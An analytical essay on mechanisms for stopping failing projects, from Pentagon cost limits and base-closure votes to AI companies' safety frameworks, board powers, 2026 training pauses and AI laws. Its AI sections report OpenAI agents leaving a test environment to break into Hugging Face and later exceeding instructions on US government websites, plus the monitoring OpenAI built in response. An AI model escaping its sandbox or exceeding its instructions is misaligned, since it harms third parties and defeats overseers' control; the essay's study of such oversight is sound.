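Under the Nunn-McCurdy rules, which date from 1982, the Pentagon must notify the US Congress when a major weapon's cost per unit rises 15% above its current baseline or 30% above its original one. A rise of 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original is a critical breach. Since 2009 the law has presumed that a programme in critical breach will end unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, and that its new cost estimate and management are sound.

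In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that 47 major programmes had breached the limits 74 times since 1997, and that 39 of those breaches were critical. The Pentagon ended only a handful of the programmes, including a naval missile defence system in 2001, an armed scout helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009.

One reason a limit on cost growth can fail to stop a US weapons programme is that the department that wants the weapon also decides whether to keep it. If the programme survives, later cost increases are measured from a new baseline. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, to continue after its estimated cost had risen 81% to about $141 billion. That decision may have been right, since the country's existing missiles are old, but it shows that a programme can far exceed the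 limit as long as the Pentagon justifies continuing it.

A programme can also breach the limit without becoming more expensive to build. Suppose developing an aircraft costs $10 billion and the Pentagon plans to buy 100 of them at $100 million each. With development included, each costs $200 million. If the Pentagon cuts the order to 50, that figure rises to $300 million, a critical breach, although each aircraft still costs $100 million to build. Because the calculation includes sunk costs, a breach can justify a review but can't settle whether the Pentagon should finish the programme. The certification is better suited to that question because it covers alternatives and future costs.

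The rules probably influence managers even before a breach, because managers want to avoid the embarrassment of one. They might control costs or, like the lenders who would not downgrade their borrowers, delay bad news. A count of cancelled projects would not show either response.

### All-or-nothing votes on military bases

By the 1980s, almost everyone in Congress agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but no member wanted to lose one. A 1977 law had made closures slow and easy to obstruct, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next eleven years.

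Congress got around its own resistance to closing military bases by using an independent commission, first in 1988 and again under a 1990 law. Under that law, the defence secretary used published criteria to propose a list of bases to close. The commission held hearings and could change the list, and the president then had to accept or reject it as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

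The procedure worked because members of Congress voted on the whole list at once. If they had voted on each base separately, they could have traded votes to save one another's bases. In a vote on the whole list, the members who were losing a base were a minority. Those who feared blame could still vote against the list and tell their voters that they had fought, but they could not block it. In October 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking that year's list.

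The first four rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995, closed 97 major bases. The contrast with the previous decade is good evidence that the procedure made a difference. The end of the Cold War also made closures easier to justify, but it can't explain all of the change because the first round came before the Berlin Wall fell.

The 2005 round was much less successful financially. The Pentagon used it to move and reorganise many units as well as to close bases. Its cost grew from an estimated $21 billion to $35 billion, and expected savings over twenty years fell from about $36 billion to $10 billion. A commission can protect members of Congress from blame only if they first agree to create it, and over the following decade Congress refused the Pentagon's repeated requests for another round.

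### Cutting off money for the Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion, the large foreign contributions its supporters had promised had not arrived, and the government had spent about $2 billion.

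The project needed new money from Congress every year. In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to end it, although President Clinton supported it. The Senate voted to keep it, and negotiators from the two chambers restored the funding. In October the House rejected their compromise by 282 to 143, and the Senate then agreed to end the project, although crews had already dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

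More than a hundred new members had entered the House in January 1993. Many of them were worried about the budget deficit, and none had voted for the project before. Since 1987, Texas had also won the accelerator, and the other states that had hoped to host it had then lost interest. Congress therefore had new decision makers as well as control of the money, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

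A legislature that can cut off a project's money may still choose to keep paying. The day before the June vote, the same House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, despite its own delays and rising costs. The Senate had also kept funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981. An outside funder can have its own reasons to escalate, especially if it is a legislature and the spending brings jobs to its members' voters.

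People still disagree about whether Congress was right to cancel the collider. Cancelling it freed money for other things, and the cost estimates might have kept rising. But in 2012 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, discovered the Higgs boson, a particle the Super Collider would also have looked for. The Super Collider was designed to reach almost three times the design energy of CERN's accelerator, so it might have discovered things that CERN could not.

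### Which designs have the best evidence?

A rule can be good at stopping projects without being good at choosing which ones to stop. The designs below are ordered roughly from best to worst supported, based on evidence that they stop projects and that they stop the right ones.

| Design | Evidence that it stops projects | Evidence that it stops the right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitors with access to results | Strong, from many trials | Strong, because trials have a comparison group |
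| New decision maker | Moderate, from experiments, banks and firms | Good in experiments, unclear in real firms |
| All-or-nothing vote on an outside body's list | Moderate, from a clear change after 1988 | Mixed, because savings varied greatly by round |
| Stopping rule set by somebody else | Mixed, from experiments | Limited to invented cases |
| Outside control of money | Clear in a few cases, absent in others | Disputed |
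| Cost limit that the project's owner can waive | Weak, with few cancellations | Unclear |
| Stopping rule that managers set for themselves | Weak, with little effect in experiments | Very little |

Monitoring boards rank first mainly because a drug trial shows what happens to similar people who don't take the drug. A war or a company's main product has no placebo group, so an equally independent board would find it harder to judge whether to stop. Also, nobody has tested the boards themselves by randomly assigning trials to run with or without one.

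Selection bias affects the whole table. Researchers tend to study projects that continued and failed, because a project that continued and succeeded doesn't look like a problem. A strict cost limit would probably have stopped the Sydney Opera House, which opened in 1973, ten years late and at about fourteen times its original budget, and is now a World Heritage site.

Most experiments have a similar bias because the experimenter makes stopping the correct answer. A technique that made people abandon every project, good or bad, would get a perfect score. Unusually, Nickel and colleagues also studied managers who gave up on a promising project too early.

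Suppose 100 projects are in trouble and 30 of them would recover if they continued. A rule that stops 80% of the projects that would fail and 30% of those that would recover would end 56 failures and 9 future successes. If stopping a failure saves $1 billion and losing a success costs $10 billion, the rule would save $56 billion and give up $90 billion. That is a net loss of $34 billion, even though 86% of the rule's decisions to stop would be correct.

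Stopping a project should take less evidence if continuing could cause serious harm. DeMets and Friedman note that a trial can require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit. A limit that makes sense for an overpriced helicopter could take effect far too late for a drug that may be killing people.

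## Have the brakes at AI companies held?

The leading AI companies have versions of most of these brakes, including written stopping rules, boards that can overrule managers and, in 2026, some pauses. So far the brakes have delayed work by weeks, nearly always because the managers themselves chose to wait. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before it had ever required a pause, and the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had to take him back within five days.

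### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

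The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons needed better protection against theft and filters to block dangerous requests. If Anthropic could not get the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. The company both wrote this stopping rule and applied it, an arrangement that worked poorly in the experiments on failing products.

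The pledge also allowed exceptions. At first, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, broadened this: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same danger levels without equivalent protection.

The rule had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, and Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. But on 14 May, eight days before releasing the first model under those safeguards, the company narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, according to its online version history (Anthropic 2026). It had already lengthened the interval between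 safety tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late, saying that rushed tests were worse tests. That may be true, but in both cases the company relaxed a rule that was supposed to bind it.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covered models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that threshold and the pledge to pause.

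### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

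These reasons rested on the usual argument from competition. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The bank lenders who resisted downgrading their borrowers had the same incentive.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, but most of the stronger ones now depend on other companies adopting them or on Anthropic having a clear lead. It will publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

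Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, while a report admitting that the risk is unacceptable would attract much less attention. They came to view the new version more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They thought it better for the company to back away from the pledge openly than to keep it and later use its footnote to get out of it. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports.

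Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but it removed the pledge at an awkward time, just as it was finding it hard to show that a model fell short of a threshold. In February 2026 both the goal and the rivals were close, so we cannot tell from this episode whether escalation or competition mattered more.

Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom is much weaker than the old pledge because nobody can accuse the company of breaking its word if it doesn't pause.

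### What happened when Anthropic crossed a threshold

The new policy has a single threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, reached when AI doubles the 2018–2024 pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, in a revised share filing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

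The decision came five days after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is slightly short of the doubling the threshold requires, so Anthropic seems to have declared it met early.

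This counts against the suspicion that the company would always find a reason not to declare. But declaring also had fewer consequences by then. Under version 3.0, a company that reaches this threshold doesn't have to pause or prove to the public that the risk is acceptable. It only has to pursue the relevant safety goals. Anthropic's readiness to declare fits its own complaint about the old policy, that people admit danger more easily when doing so has few consequences for them.

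Twenty days later it announced that it was delaying its next model, but it presented the delay as a voluntary step.

### The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety staff advises on each model, management decides, and a committee of directors oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built on similar thresholds. Both frameworks contain some version of Anthropic's escape clause.

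| Framework | What happens at a threshold | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Safeguards must be ready, or the company pauses | It may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Existing safeguards stay, and the company pursues its published goals | It need not adopt most of the stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At "high", safeguards before release; at "critical", no further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its requirements |
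| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The company applies safeguards matched to the danger | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |

OpenAI's clause sets conditions for lowering a requirement. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has really changed the level of risk, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

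Such clauses make sense in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it were sure the others would too. But the clauses don't provide that assurance. If each company's strictest safeguards depend on what the others do, every company can follow its own rules without any of them adopting those safeguards.

### Boards that can overrule managers

OpenAI's directors had unusual power in November 2023. They ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

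More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By the following Wednesday Altman was back, and three of the four had left the board. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, ranks this episode as the smallest of the industry's brakes so far, behind government action and the companies' own proposals to slow down.

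A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing concluded that the directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development, so the episode was not a clean test of a safety brake. But it does show that a legal power has little effect if everyone affected can go elsewhere. OpenAI's staff could turn to Microsoft for funding and computing power, whereas Nixon had no other source of money when Congress cut him off.

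In October 2025, OpenAI became a more conventional company, still under the non-profit's control. As part of the agreement that allowed the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. Altman and other executives announced the 2026 pauses, so those pauses don't show whether the committee would overrule the executives.

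Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewers. If the company justifies a model partly by arguing that the model adds little to the risk other companies already create, both the trust and the board must approve the report.

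The founders control almost all other votes through their single share. Fortune reported in October that this control will end once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's powers have no end date, but an amendment can change them.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who want it to move faster. It is less clear whether it restrains the founders. There is no public record of the trust blocking a model or removing an executive. Trustees who tried would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors, because the staff might side with the founders.

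### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was responding to the July incident in which its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be a "critical" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company was also moving resources to safety work.

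The pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. Liu (2026) reported in Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, that OpenAI had stopped this training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Some of the work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

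OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring. It wanted automated systems to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and estimated that this monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the agents intended in July. According to Yang in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI had not used them in that test because it underestimated the model.

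Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a "critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It held back much of the work on Astra, but released the model, with a "critical" rating, only 16 days after the announcement. The rule probably affected when OpenAI released the model and what protections came with it. But the rule could not show whether those protections were good enough, because OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result. Some readers of the August statement asked how anyone outside the company could check.

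OpenAI paused training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Outsiders had trouble telling when the pause began and ended. Condon reports that the decision to halt came hours after the disclosure on 25 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start at about 20 September. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access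 for the models in training. A rival that paused to match OpenAI could therefore have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment.

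| Stop in 2026 | What stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for some work, longer for the rest |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks |

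Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. It called this waiting period an experiment.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks it may be slightly more. The two claims are compatible because Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland was estimating when the danger arrives. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during the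 delay, and the January run will benefit from them.

The 14-day rule could matter more, though it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept the rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself.

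Critics of the industry's pace were unimpressed by Amodei's offer to slow down. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. Outsiders can't check the original schedule. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

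### Do the pauses count against escalation?

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in three months, and Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident had forced it to. A leader who was escalating commitment would be expected to play down bad news and press on. OpenAI's first pause also came at a bad time commercially. Liu reports that investors were disappointed because the company's revenue had grown by only 18% between the first and second quarters, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

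However, neither company used a pause to reconsider its larger commitment, and a leader can accept a short delay to protect such a commitment. Johnson's bombing pause of 1965–66, for example, partly served to prepare the public for more troops. OpenAI had costly new monitoring in place by the end of its pauses, so they were more than a display, but the monitoring also made it easier to defend continuing.

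Competition explains the length of the pauses better than escalation of commitment does, because each company could pause that long and still keep its position among its competitors. A pause lasting longer than a company's lead would be much stronger evidence that its leaders put safety first.

Profit is hard to rule out as a motive for the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had since fallen below their original price of $83. On the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to $98.85, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) quotes in a later post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also links the rise to the news. One morning's trading proves little about why Amodei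 chose to delay, but it does suggest that investors will tolerate a short pause, so fear of the stock market is a poor reason never to pause.

### What the law can stop

Early AI laws borrowed heavily from the companies' own frameworks. Three of them require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the European Union's AI Act. The three laws differ in what happens if a model turns out to be too dangerous.

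| Law | Main duties | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (European Union) | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market; fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue |

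Neither state law lets an official block a model for being too dangerous. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban out of the final law. The fines are also small compared with AI companies' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

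SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company can still rewrite its rules, but it must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate document to meet its legal duties, so California cannot necessarily enforce the promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Europe's powers are stronger. A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, and signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, which would cost a company a lot of money, but it cannot stop an American company from training the model or using it internally in the United States.

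The American government has shown it can act without a dedicated law on frontier AI. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's as well, according to Parekh. This is the clearest case of an outsider stopping a leading AI company, and the 20-day removal lasted longer than OpenAI's September pause. But it depended on an administration whose president said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

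### The proposals of November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes a more permanent brake for the government. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outside evaluators would check their work. The government could then block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Unacceptable risk is a lower bar than the imminent catastrophe in Anthropic's leaked bill, and officials could act through an administrative process instead of going to court.

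Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also proposed letting states pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, and that the safety practices it hopes others will copy are "woefully inadequate".

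The most specific proposal is to write a version of the 14-day rule into law. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. That is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

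Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would limit experiments with old models as well as new ones, so a company could not avoid it by going back to its previous model. Altman and Brockman's proposal, published the same day as Amodei's essay, would limit the models' abilities. Both their plan and Amodei's require somebody to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for it to proceed. Lifland thinks disputes over that judgement are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so weak, but he would still rather leave the decision to the government than to the companies.
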